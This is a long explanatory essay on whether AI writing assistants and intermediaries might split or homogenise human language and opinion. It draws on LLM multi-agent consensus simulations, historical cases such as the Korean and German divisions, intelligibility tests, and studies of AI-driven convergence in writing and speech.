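One reason is that copies of a model tend to favour the same answer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) models this in the naming game by giving agents who know both words a fixed preference for one of them. Suppose everyone who knows both words says "couch" nine times out of ten. Ben then passes "couch" on to a friend in 45 per cent of his exchanges, compared with 25 per cent without the preference, while Anna passes on "sofa" in only 5 per cent of hers. "Couch" is therefore nine times as likely as "sofa" to cross the link, and a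 single link may be enough for it to win.

In large populations, such a preference can settle the result in advance. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises a study in which, above a certain population size, the agents chose the same word in every run that reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually came to agree, but their final opinion depended more on the topic than on their starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it stayed against it. On veganism, groups drifted in favour. The shape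 of the network affected how fast the agents agreed. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also found that predictions of such discussions need a term for the model's own bias, and that some predictions were almost as accurate when they left out the influence of other agents.

Researchers disagree about how much the network matters beyond speed. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, and used the results to simulate populations of 10,000. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the population's average final opinion. In smaller groups of real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

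Passaro and colleagues, who used choice probabilities taken from four models, found that the network mattered more. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks, and some pairs of words reached agreement on one kind of network but not on another. But the network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

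In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that a network's structure can keep conventions separate. They had 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash choose among ten letters, and gave each agent three neighbours. Centralised or clustered networks consistently kept more competing letters than networks in which every agent was only a few steps from every other. In the centralised networks, agents with a longer memory settled sooner, but into separate local conventions.

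Much of this disagreement may come from what the agents had to agree on. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert first checked that the model did not favour any of the ten letters. Passaro and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she", and Dhayalkar used claims that were true, false or uncertain. A model is likely to lean one way on each of these. Two groups with the same leaning can reach the same answer without communicating, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether contact matters.

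The starting arrangement of opinions matters too. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had 25 agents discuss contested questions such as immigration and abortion. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less varied opinions than the same agents working alone. One network had two blocks with few links between them, but the blocks ended up clearly different in only one of 36 runs. This is a weak test of separation because each block began with opinions from both sides.

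In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship, on networks sorted by opinion to different degrees. With a small Llama model, agents who often met opponents moved quickly towards agreeing that it is the same ship, while agents who met only like-minded ones kept a range of opinions. With a small Gemma model, opinions hardly moved on any network until the researchers told agents what their neighbours thought. Mixed networks then moved towards agreement, while fully sorted ones stayed split.

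These experiments used small or older models, and newer ones may have different leanings or stick to instructions better. Still, the results suggest that if two opposing groups send delegates that run on the same model, the delegates may agree too easily, for reasons neither group gave them.

### What the simulations cannot establish about people

The thresholds of 18 and 30 per cent apply to six communities of five simulated agents. Sains and colleagues chose their network as an example and don't claim that real communities look like it. The naming game gives a range close to the lower threshold, but other rules give no threshold. Palombi and Toti point out that in the voter model, where agents copy a neighbour, communities eventually agree however isolated they are. The general claim that groups with little contact are slower to agree is much safer than any particular percentage.

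A more basic difficulty is that all three models start with agents who have not yet agreed on a language and show whether they come to share one, while the fear about AI intermediaries is that a shared language will split into several. The naming game can't produce that split. Once every agent has the same single word, every exchange succeeds, and the agents keep the word even if the groups lose all links to each other. The model with rewiring also stops changing once all agents share every trait.

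The naming game can, however, describe what happens to new words. Each new object, technology or political idea starts a new game, and groups with little contact may settle on different names for it while still sharing all their old vocabulary. If new terms replaced 1 per cent of the vocabulary each year, and each group always chose its own, about 18 per cent of the vocabulary would differ after 20 years. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is extreme, but they illustrate how gradual the process could be.

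The naming game also leaves out semantic divergence. Baronchelli explains that it excludes homonyms, so no word can mean two things. After a failed exchange, the speaker can point at the object, which works for a couch but not for an abstract idea like fairness. The learning model allows semantic divergence, but every agent starts with the same 256 meanings, whereas people can also disagree about which ideas exist.

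Sains and colleagues mention two other features of real speech that their model lacks. Many people speak more than one language, so they can keep "couch" for one group and "sofa" for another instead of deleting either. Bilinguals could let communities understand each other even when contact is far too rare for their languages to merge. People also use language to show which group they belong to, and this may keep groups apart even when they talk often.

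Some experiments with people match the models. Passaro and colleagues cite one in which people playing the naming game reached general agreement when anyone could meet anyone, but not when they could talk only to the nearest people in a line or to a few random partners. This supports the idea that the pattern of contact affects whether people agree, at least when strangers are naming something in a laboratory, but it doesn't show how much contact a country would need to reach agreement.

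Applying the models to AI intermediaries would also require knowing how many messages between groups still contain the writer's own words when people read them. Nobody seems to have published this figure. X or Meta could estimate it for posts in other languages by counting how often people read the original. Measuring it would be much harder for private assistants that reword messages within one language.

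## How languages and shared meanings have actually come apart

The simulated agents in network models fail to agree on a language mainly because they have too little contact. Linguists who study real communities agree that contact matters, but they have found that it also matters whom people have contact with and whether they want to sound alike. There are also historical cases, with known dates, in which one language split into two or failed to split.

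### Why groups begin to speak differently

Every language changes a little with each generation. While two groups talk to each other, many of the changes spread between them. Once a border or a mountain range separates them, each group's changes no longer reach the other, and the differences add up.

Language changes often spread between groups through slight contacts. Milroy and Milroy (1985), in *Linguistic change, social network and speaker innovation*, argued from fieldwork in Belfast that close-knit groups of relatives, neighbours and workmates keep their members' speech close to the group's norms, while new forms arrive through acquaintances. In one case, a vowel spread from Protestant east Belfast to young women in a Catholic district in the west, although sectarian violence kept the two populations apart and few people had friends on the other side. The women worked in a shop that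 served customers from both populations, and had apparently picked up the pronunciation through brief exchanges over the counter.

Close-knit groups still matter in the later stages of a language change. hellog (2021), a blog on the history of English, quotes a summary of research by Helena Raumolin-Brunberg, who found that mobile people with many weak ties led changes at the start, and influential people at the centre of their communities led them later.

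If this is right, AI intermediaries could isolate a group even if friends still talked to each other directly. They would only need to handle its members' exchanges with shop assistants, officials and strangers, which are probably the ones people would be happiest to hand over.

Contact can make people speak less alike as well as more alike. In the 1970s, the psychologist Howard Giles began developing accommodation theory, which holds that speakers adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. They converge, picking up some of the other person's accent, speed or vocabulary, when they want approval or an easier conversation, and diverge when they want to stress that they belong to a different group. Giles and Richard Bourhis published an experiment in 1977 in which adults learning Welsh answered questions from a man with a prestigious English accent. After he called Welsh a dying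 language, those who cared most about being Welsh broadened their Welsh accents.

Long-term change may be the sum of many such small adjustments, which an assistant that rewrites messages makes in the sender's place.

Governments can also use speech to mark who belongs. North Korea adopted a law on 18 January 2023 to "eliminate" South Korean ways of speaking, according to *The State of the World's Human Rights; North Korea 2023*. Daily NK, a news outlet that obtained the full text, reports that the law sets a maximum penalty of death and calls for public executions. Such a harsh ban suggests that South Korean speech had been spreading in the North despite very little direct contact.

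### How linguists test mutual intelligibility

Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues (2017), in *Mutual intelligibility between closely related languages in Europe*, tested 1,833 university-educated people aged 18 to 33 on 16 Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages. In a cloze test, each listener heard a text of about 200 words in a language related to their own, split into twelve fragments. A beep replaced one word in each fragment, and the listener had 30 seconds to choose the missing word from a list of twelve on the screen. Pointing at a word showed its translation, so listeners who had followed the sentence could still answer if they didn't know the missing word. Random guessing would get about 8 per cent right.

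The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. The last column includes only people who had not studied the language at school and had rarely heard or read it.

| Listeners | Language they heard | All listeners | Little previous exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovaks | Czech | 95 | none available |
| Czechs | Slovak | 93 | 88 |
| Slovenes | Croatian | 79 | 72 |
| Croats | Slovene | 44 | 41 |
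| Portuguese | Spanish | 77 | 62 |
| Spaniards | Portuguese | 37 | 36 |
| Swedes | Danish | 63 | 56 |
| Danes | Swedish | 57 | 44 |
| English | Danish | 8 | 8 |

Other studies had found that Danes and Swedes can converse, with some effort, while each speaks their own language. Gooskens and colleagues therefore proposed a score of 40 per cent as a tentative threshold for successful communication. English listeners fell short of that threshold with Danish and showed no sign of understanding it, since they scored no better than chance.

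Mutual intelligibility between two languages can differ by direction. Portuguese speakers follow Spanish much better than Spanish speakers follow Portuguese, perhaps because Portuguese has more vowels and its speakers drop more syllables. One group can therefore stop understanding the other while the other still understands it.

Exposure raises the scores, and it can continue after a political union ends. Czechs and Slovaks understood each other better than any other pair, even though most of these listeners were still children or not yet born when Czechoslovakia broke up in 1993. Every Slovak in the sample had too much contact with Czech to count as unexposed.

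The test probably underestimates how well people would understand each other in person, because the speakers on the recordings didn't know that foreigners would hear them and the listeners couldn't ask anyone to slow down. A little teaching also helps a lot. Gooskens and colleagues cite an experiment in which Czechs understood Croatian substantially better after four and a half hours of lessons on how its words and sounds correspond to those of Czech.

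A cloze test would be a poor measure of semantic divergence. Supporters of two American parties would presumably score close to 100 per cent on a neutral English text, even if they understood "freedom" very differently.

### The usual speed

In the 1950s, the American linguist Morris Swadesh tried to find a standard rate of language change. He drew up lists of basic meanings, such as "hand", "water" and "die", for which nearly every language has its own word. By his estimate, a language keeps about 86 per cent of the words on the 100-item list over a thousand years. If two branches of a language change independently, the chance that both keep a given word over that time is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74 per cent. After t thousand years, the share of words they still have in common is 0.86 to the power 2t, which is about 97 per cent after a century and 55 per cent after two thousand years.

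Linguists distrust the idea that languages lose basic vocabulary at a constant rate, because languages with long written records haven't done so. Icelandic and literary Norwegian both descend from Old Norse, but Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt pointed out in 1962 that Icelandic had lost only about 4 per cent of its basic vocabulary per thousand years, while literary Norwegian had lost about 20 per cent.

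Such differences make the method unreliable for dating. If two branches split a thousand years ago and both changed as slowly as Icelandic, they would share 92 per cent of the list, and Swadesh's formula would date the split to about 270 years ago. If both changed as fast as Norwegian, they would share 64 per cent, and the formula would date the split to almost 1,500 years ago. Iceland's scattered farming families had strong ties to one another and few to outsiders, which fits Milroy and Milroy's account of why some communities resist change, but distance from other languages may explain just as much of Icelandic's slow change.

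The formula is still useful for rough estimates. Two branches that separated in 1945 would share nearly 98 per cent of the list today. But basic words change the slowest, and political and technical vocabulary can change much faster.

### Two Koreas and two Germanies

Korea's division in 1945 is the nearest thing to an experiment in splitting a modern language. In 2014, the linguistics blog Language Log's *Is Korean diverging into two languages?* quoted Han Young-un, chief editor of a dictionary that a joint North-South team was compiling. He estimated that the two countries differed in a third of everyday words and up to two-thirds of those used in business and official settings. He said architects from North and South would probably have trouble building a house together. Korea Exposé's *Is North Korean Different From South Korean?* reports that by late 2016 the dictionary committee put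 the differences at 38 per cent of ordinary vocabulary and 66 per cent of specialist terms.

Despite these figures, Han also said that basic communication was still no problem. Both can be true only if many of the differing words are easy to guess. For example, "cup" is *k'ŏp* in the South and *koppu* in the North. A dictionary editor has to record both, but a visitor would still understand. The two countries also did not start from one uniform language. Jongseong Park, a reader of Language Log, wrote that regional dialects within each country differ far more than the two standard languages do.

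Computer measurements also show a gap between North and South Korean. *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025) reports that language software failed to recognise a larger share of the words in North Korean news than in South Korean web pages, mostly because of spellings of foreign names and some distinctly Northern words. But it warns that comparing news with general web text may exaggerate the difference, and that state media may not reflect how North Koreans talk at home. According to *Learning How to Translate North Korean through South Korean* (2022), the grammar is still the same, although public translation systems at that time couldn't handle words used only in the North.

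Government policy caused much of the divergence between North and South Korean. Melbourne Asia Review's *Do you speak North Korean or South Korean?* describes how Kim Il-sung called in the 1960s for new, purely Korean words to replace those of Chinese, Japanese and English origin. A flood became "big water", and a perm became "fried hair". North Korea tried to introduce about 50,000 new words between 1974 and 1978 and later cut the number to 25,000. About 10,200, roughly a fifth of the number first planned, reached the official dictionary in 1986, even though the dictatorship controlled every school and newspaper. Meanwhile, the South adopted thousands of English words without any plan.

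North Koreans who move to the South have more trouble with the differences in language than outsiders expect. In one study cited by Melbourne Asia Review, only 3.3 per cent of South Korean experts on the North thought language caused friction between the two peoples, while more than 70 per cent of North Korean refugees reported much or considerable difficulty with it. The refugees' answers are better evidence of daily life, though their difficulties included accents, English expressions and embarrassment as well as unknown words. Language Magazine reports that when the two countries formed a joint ice hockey team for the 2018 Olympics, staff taped lists of differing terms to the players' lockers.

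Some words have different meanings in South and North Korea. *Tongji* can mean a friend or colleague in the South, but it means a comrade in the North. *Agassi* is a polite way to address a young woman in Seoul, but in Pyongyang it has come to suggest a "slave of feudal society". *DPRK-BERT* (2021), a paper on adapting a language model to North Korean, lists differences in word meaning and use first among the differences between the two varieties.

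Germany was divided for a shorter time and less completely. According to *The Language of Reunification*, an article from the German Historical Museum, the East German leader Walter Ulbricht was wrong to declare in 1970 that the common language was unravelling. About 94 per cent of the roughly 10,000 words in East Germans' general vocabulary were also in use in the West, and in private East Germans hardly spoke differently from West Germans. Many also followed Western radio and television, so they heard how West Germans spoke even when they couldn't visit.

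East Germany quickly gave some old words new senses, though grammar hardly changed. Barbara Delli Castelli describes several of these new senses in a chapter of Bassi's *Words of Power, the Power of Words* (2019). Soviet influence after 1945 turned *Brigade*, a military unit, into the name for a small team of factory workers. *Patenschaft*, which means being a godparent, also came to mean the formal support that a group of workers gave to another group or person. *Agitation* had a positive sense in the East, where it meant informing and persuading the masses.

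After reunification in 1990, East Germans took up between 2,000 and 3,000 Western words, while only about 14 Eastern words and phrases entered general use. Many of the Western words named things that East Germans had never dealt with, such as the annual adjustment of income tax, so definitions alone were of limited help. A language advice line that a university in the East opened in 1993 was very popular. By 2004, the linguist Manfred Hellmann judged that the two varieties of German had converged. Fourteen years of renewed contact had reversed the effects of 45 years of division, but East Germans, who had less power, had done nearly all the adjusting.

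### New names for old languages

A language can also split officially while its speakers go on understanding one another. When Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s, Serbo-Croatian gave way to Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and later Montenegrin as official languages. Croatia promoted words that sounded less Serbian, adding to older differences such as the names of the months, which are Slavic in Croatian and Latin in Serbian. But all four standards grew out of the same group of dialects, and their speakers talk to one another without an interpreter. When a cinema in Zagreb showed the Serbian film *Rane* with Croatian subtitles in 1999, the audience laughed at the subtitles. In 2017, thousands of people from the four countries signed a declaration that they have a common language.

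Hindi and Urdu have moved further apart, mainly in writing and formal speech. They have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary, so a Hindi speaker from Delhi and an Urdu speaker from Lahore can chat about food or family, but they may struggle with each other's news bulletins. The two languages use different scripts, and since the nineteenth century Hindi has drawn its learned words mostly from Sanskrit, and Urdu from Persian and Arabic. A prime minister is *pradhan mantri* in Hindi and *vazir-e-azam* in Urdu. This divergence is bad for deliberation because the languages differ most in the vocabulary of law and government.

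### Treating partisan English as two languages

Even within one country, political opponents may come to use words differently. In *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in 86.6 million comments on American news channels' YouTube videos. They treated the English of CNN and Fox News commenters as two different languages and used software to translate between them.

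The method takes four steps:

1. Assign each user to the channel on which they commented more often, and take the same amount of text from each group.
2. For each group separately, represent every word as a long list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. Line up the two sets of numbers, using very common words such as "the" and "of" as fixed points, on the assumption that both groups use them alike.
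4. For each of the 5,000 most frequent remaining words, find the closest word in the other group's set. If it is the same word, the groups use it in similar contexts.

In 2020, 90.2 per cent of words in the CNN comments translated to themselves in the Fox comments. Among the other 490 or so, "democrats" translated to "republicans" and "black lives matter" to "all lives matter". In a comparison of Fox with the smaller channel OANN, "mask" translated to "muzzle".

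Much of the remaining 9.8 per cent has little to do with politics. Comments on CNN and on MSNBC, two channels with similar audiences, matched on only 94.2 per cent of words. The extra mismatch between CNN and Fox was therefore 4 percentage points, or about 200 words. Of 100 mismatched pairs that the researchers checked by hand, 23 were near-synonyms such as "lmao" and "lol", and three were misspellings. The method also needs a lot of text. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues cut every sample to the size of OANN's, the match with CNN fell to 61.1 per cent for Fox and 62.0 per cent for MSNBC, so the two channels hardly differed on this measure.

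The political pairs don't necessarily show different meanings either. CNN commenters wrote that Republicans were traitors, and Fox commenters wrote the same about Democrats. The software pairs the two names because they appear in the same place in the same insult, but both sides know which party each name refers to. They disagree because they understand each other's words, much like the French and Japanese users of X. The software can also miss a real difference in meaning. It could translate "freedom" to itself even if the two groups meant rather different things by it, as long as no other word came closer.

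Later work has the same difficulty. *Exploring Polarization of Users Behavior on Twitter* (2021) applied the method to supporters and opponents of the 2019 protests in South America and found differences mainly in words about ideology, politics and the protests themselves. In 2023, Ding, Horning and Rho compared a decade of captions from CNN and Fox News broadcasts and found that the two channels discussed the same keywords in increasingly different contexts, especially after 2016. This is good evidence that partisans talk about the same subjects differently. To show that they misunderstand each other, researchers would have to ask people what they think an opponent's sentence means, then ask the opponent whether that is what they meant.

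### Small groups and large ones

Languages can form within an afternoon in laboratory experiments. In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari had 144 Dutch speakers invent languages in 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. One person typed a description of a moving shape in made-up words, and a partner tried to pick the right scene from eight. Partners changed every round, and by the end the groups were describing 23 different scenes.

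All groups began with arbitrary words, and many later developed rules. In one large group's language, "wowo-ik" meant a particular shape moving up and to the right, with "wowo" for the shape, "i" for up and "k" for right. The larger groups developed such systems faster, and their final languages were more systematic. People with only three partners can memorise everyone's favourite labels, but with seven partners, following a rule becomes easier. Members of the larger groups ended up agreeing with one another about as much as members of the small groups did, although each pair had worked together half as often.

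The small groups' outcomes varied much more. In some groups people agreed closely on labels, while in others they kept their own to the end. Raviv and colleagues conclude that small communities are more vulnerable to drift, or random change.

*The Role of Social Network Structure in the Emergence of Linguistic Structure* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2020) varied who could talk to whom in groups of eight. In some groups everyone met everyone, while in others only half of the possible pairs ever met. On average, this made no significant difference to how systematic or how widely shared the languages became. Groups with sparse, evenly spread ties varied the most from one another, and groups with one well-connected member varied the least in how far their members agreed. The experiment doesn't contradict the simulations in which rare contact keeps communities apart, because half of all possible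 ties is still a lot of contact and none of these networks consisted of separate communities.

Large groups may even arrive at similar ideas without talking to each other. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* describes a game in which 1,480 Americans, in groups of 2 to 50, named and sorted unfamiliar shapes. Small groups came up with categories very different from one another's, while separate groups of 50 tended to settle on similar ones. All the players were native English speakers, which may have made their categories more alike.

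These results suggest that the size of an isolated group matters. If AI intermediaries divided a country into two camps of a hundred million people, each camp would still be full of strangers who have to make themselves clear to one another. As *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* points out, strangers bring different knowledge and expectations to a conversation. A few friends who talk mostly among themselves and let their assistants handle communication with everyone else could drift much further from the language other people use.

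### What pulls speech together

Most people alive today have seen differences in speech shrink. Linguists call this dialect levelling. When speakers of different dialects mix, the most local features tend to disappear first. Paul Kerswill and Ann Williams studied this in Milton Keynes, an English new town where families from many places settled after 1967. The older children spoke more like one another than like their parents, so a new local way of speaking had begun to form within a single generation.

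Dialects can become more alike even while a language is splitting. On the South Korean island of Jeju, other Koreans can hardly understand the traditional speech, and some linguists count it as a separate language. Park writes on Language Log that young islanders now mostly speak standard Korean. South Koreans have thus become easier for one another to understand during the same decades that their language grew apart from the North's.

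Shared media don't explain all of this. For most of the late twentieth century, Americans watched the same few television networks, yet William Labov and his colleagues found that the accents of some large cities were diverging. Around the Great Lakes, a chain of vowel changes made "block" sound to outsiders a little like "black". In more recent studies, younger speakers in several of these cities are abandoning the changes, long after network television's peak.

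One explanation, from accommodation theory, is that people adjust their speech to someone who can answer them, and a newsreader can't. But strong attachment to a programme may have some effect. Jane Stuart-Smith and colleagues reported in 2013 that Glasgow teenagers who were emotionally involved in the London soap opera *EastEnders* were more likely to use some London pronunciations, such as "fink" for "think". Contact with friends and relatives in England also played a part.

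The American accents show that two groups can watch the same programmes every night and still come to speak differently, so co-exposure alone is not a reliable way to keep their speech alike. In this case, though, the groups had no trouble understanding each other.

### Years or centuries

People can lose shared facts almost immediately, without any change in their language, because two news feeds can differ from the first day. In 1990, the income tax adjustment puzzled East Germans because they had never had one, even though the word for it was ordinary German.

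Shared words can take on different senses within a few years if people have a strong reason to change how they use them. *Brigade* had its new meaning in the Soviet zone soon after the war. But only some words changed like this, mostly words about politics and work, and a government was pushing the new usage. Such changes are probably slower without that pressure. The partisan comparisons show how quickly people can start talking about a subject differently, but not how often this leads to a difference in meaning.

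People normally take many centuries to lose a common language altogether. Danish and Swedish began to separate roughly a thousand years ago, and young Danes and Swedes with little exposure to the other language still scored 44 and 56 per cent on the cloze test. AI intermediaries would have to make languages diverge about twenty times as fast for two halves of an English-speaking country to grow that far apart in fifty years. They would also have to overcome schools, migration and everything else that now makes people in the same country sound more alike.

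## The pull towards sameness when many people use the same models

AI systems may make people sound more alike. This possibility is the main challenge to the fragmentation argument, because groups are less likely to drift apart if their assistants push them all towards the same phrasing, and perhaps the same opinions.

A few companies' models now write for hundreds of millions of people, and these models tend to give typical answers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model reproduces the probabilities of the text it learned from, so it is most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. Companies then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting that this step may reduce variety further. The training text is also a narrow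 sample of language, because it consists of writing and scripted dialogue and includes very little of the unscripted conversation that makes up most human speech (Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer, *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier on Security).

### How a shared model narrows differences

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe the effect on writers mathematically. Each author has a preferred style, r, which records how often they use various words and constructions. The model has its own style, q. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the author conforms to the model. Over time, the author's style settles at

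(1 − λ)r + λq.

Suppose that Anna calls street protests "riots" 10 per cent of the time, Ben 30 per cent, and the model they both use 50 per cent. If λ is 0.8, Anna ends up at 42 per cent and Ben at 46. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4, which is 1 − λ times its original size.

A company might also retrain the model on what its users write. Thejaswi and colleagues show that retraining changes which style everyone moves towards, but doesn't change the final gap between users if they all conform equally. These results come from theory and simulations, so experiments are needed to measure how far real people conform.

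### Picking up a machine's words

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity and one about a favourite festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly chose which participants got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

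The researchers measured similarity by comparing the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which software represents a text. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, mostly because the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indians' errors.

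The suggestions also affected what people wrote about. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, called Diwali a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would describe almost any festival.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels imply, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them. Many differences also remained, since a simple classifier could still identify a text's country 83.5 per cent of the time with suggestions, compared with 90.6 per cent without them. Only the emails became hard to tell apart, with accuracy falling from 82.9 to 60 per cent.

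The Indian participants in this experiment had the suggestions on their screens. Homogenisation would go deeper if people kept using a model's words when they weren't using the model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and later extended their data to April 2026. They had GPT models edit texts that people had written earlier, and found which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list. They then searched 824,634 podcast episodes, after using software to remove scripted ones, and compared each favoured word with a mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

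In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44 per cent above the comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. Twenty-eight of the 36 words that the models favoured most became more common. In sports podcasts, "delve" declined slightly.

The rise of "delve" in science podcasts did not last. Newer models use it less, and many people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. By the last six months of data, science podcasters were using it about 15 per cent less than the comparison predicted. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

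Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but millions of people can use the same chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the habit lasts beyond a single session.

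People also carry an assistant's words into conversations with one another, though not many of them. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered customer complaints with the help of a ChatGPT assistant that was either warm or formal. Each then talked to an interviewer for about five minutes. On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words that the participant's own assistant had used, compared with 2.79 that the assistant of a random participant in the other group had used. The assistant's style therefore accounted for about one extra matching word in every five utterances.

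In a second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle while a voice assistant made occasional remarks. After the assistant named an object, the share of mentions using its term rose by about 6 percentage points, or about 15 when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Everyone in these teams heard the assistant, and neither experiment tested whether people who have never used an assistant pick up its words from those who have, which would strongly affect how far the effect spreads.

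### How alike the models are

Two groups that use different companies' models will converge only if the models are similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries and collected 50 answers to each from every model. On their embedding measure, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers seemed to fall into two groups, comparing time to either a river or a weaver.

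*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a subject, a language and a format. In its tests, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

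Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models of their own choosing, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has shown that a human sample would be more varied. The researchers tried to collect a human sample online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

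Rewording the request can increase variety. When researchers asked models for a metaphor that avoided clichés or the answer most models would give, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35. Companies could build such instructions into their products, since most users presumably won't add them on their own.

### Looking for sameness in public writing

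If models were making people much more alike, we would expect to see it on large websites. Liu had reported that conservatives on Reddit began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals changed far less. Liu and Shu (2026) overturned that result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They reanalysed 6.06 million comments from the forums r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal and found that the similarity score mostly measured how long the comments were.

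Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Because longer texts score as more similar on this measure, the comments seemed to grow more varied as they shrank, then seemed to turn towards sameness when the shrinking stopped. To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, and 81 per cent of the apparent difference between the two camps remained. Once they corrected for length, neither camp became suddenly more uniform after ChatGPT. They also found no homogenisation in 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

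The corrected data do show comments from the left and right becoming more alike, but this happened too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. In r/AskConservatives, the distance between the two sides' average comments fell by a factor of eight between 2019 and 2022 and then levelled off. In r/AskALiberal, it fell by a factor of about three and has since risen slightly.

Scientific writing shows a similar pattern. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes classifiers that guess an author's first language from a paper written in English. Their scores fell by 10 to 12 points over the period studied, but most of the drop came before large language models, around the time neural machine translation arrived in 2016. The drop after these models appeared was not statistically significant. Yet when researchers had a language model rewrite the papers, the rewriting removed more traces of the authors'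 first languages than had disappeared over the period studied.

The experiments and the website data are compatible. Liu and Shu's criticism applies mainly to comparisons over time, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared texts of similar length from the same period. AI suggestions can clearly make texts more alike when people accept them, but the effect outside the laboratory has so far been modest. Many people still type their own Reddit comments, and an effect on the rest may be too small to notice among the forum's other changes.

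### Whether chatbots pull opinion to the centre

Some writers expect AI to make opinions more alike too. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* quotes a Financial Times article arguing that radio and television gave experts and elites most of the airtime because they were expensive to enter, while the printing press and TikTok let in radical and anti-establishment voices. On this view, chatbots are more like television. The philosopher Dan Williams calls their effect "technocratising". According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, he argues that social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to views from outside the elite, and that language models now move people back towards expert consensus.

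In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots using survey data on tens of thousands of people's political views. He reports that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards more moderate, expert-aligned ones. The chatbots did not all nudge people towards the same point, however, and Grok's average nudge was towards the centre-right.

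People can move towards expert opinion without moving closer to one another. If Democrats and Republicans both move five points in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations between people and language models with deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses policy after reading balanced information. Across 65 policy questions, the conversations tended to change opinions in the same direction as the polls. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations did.

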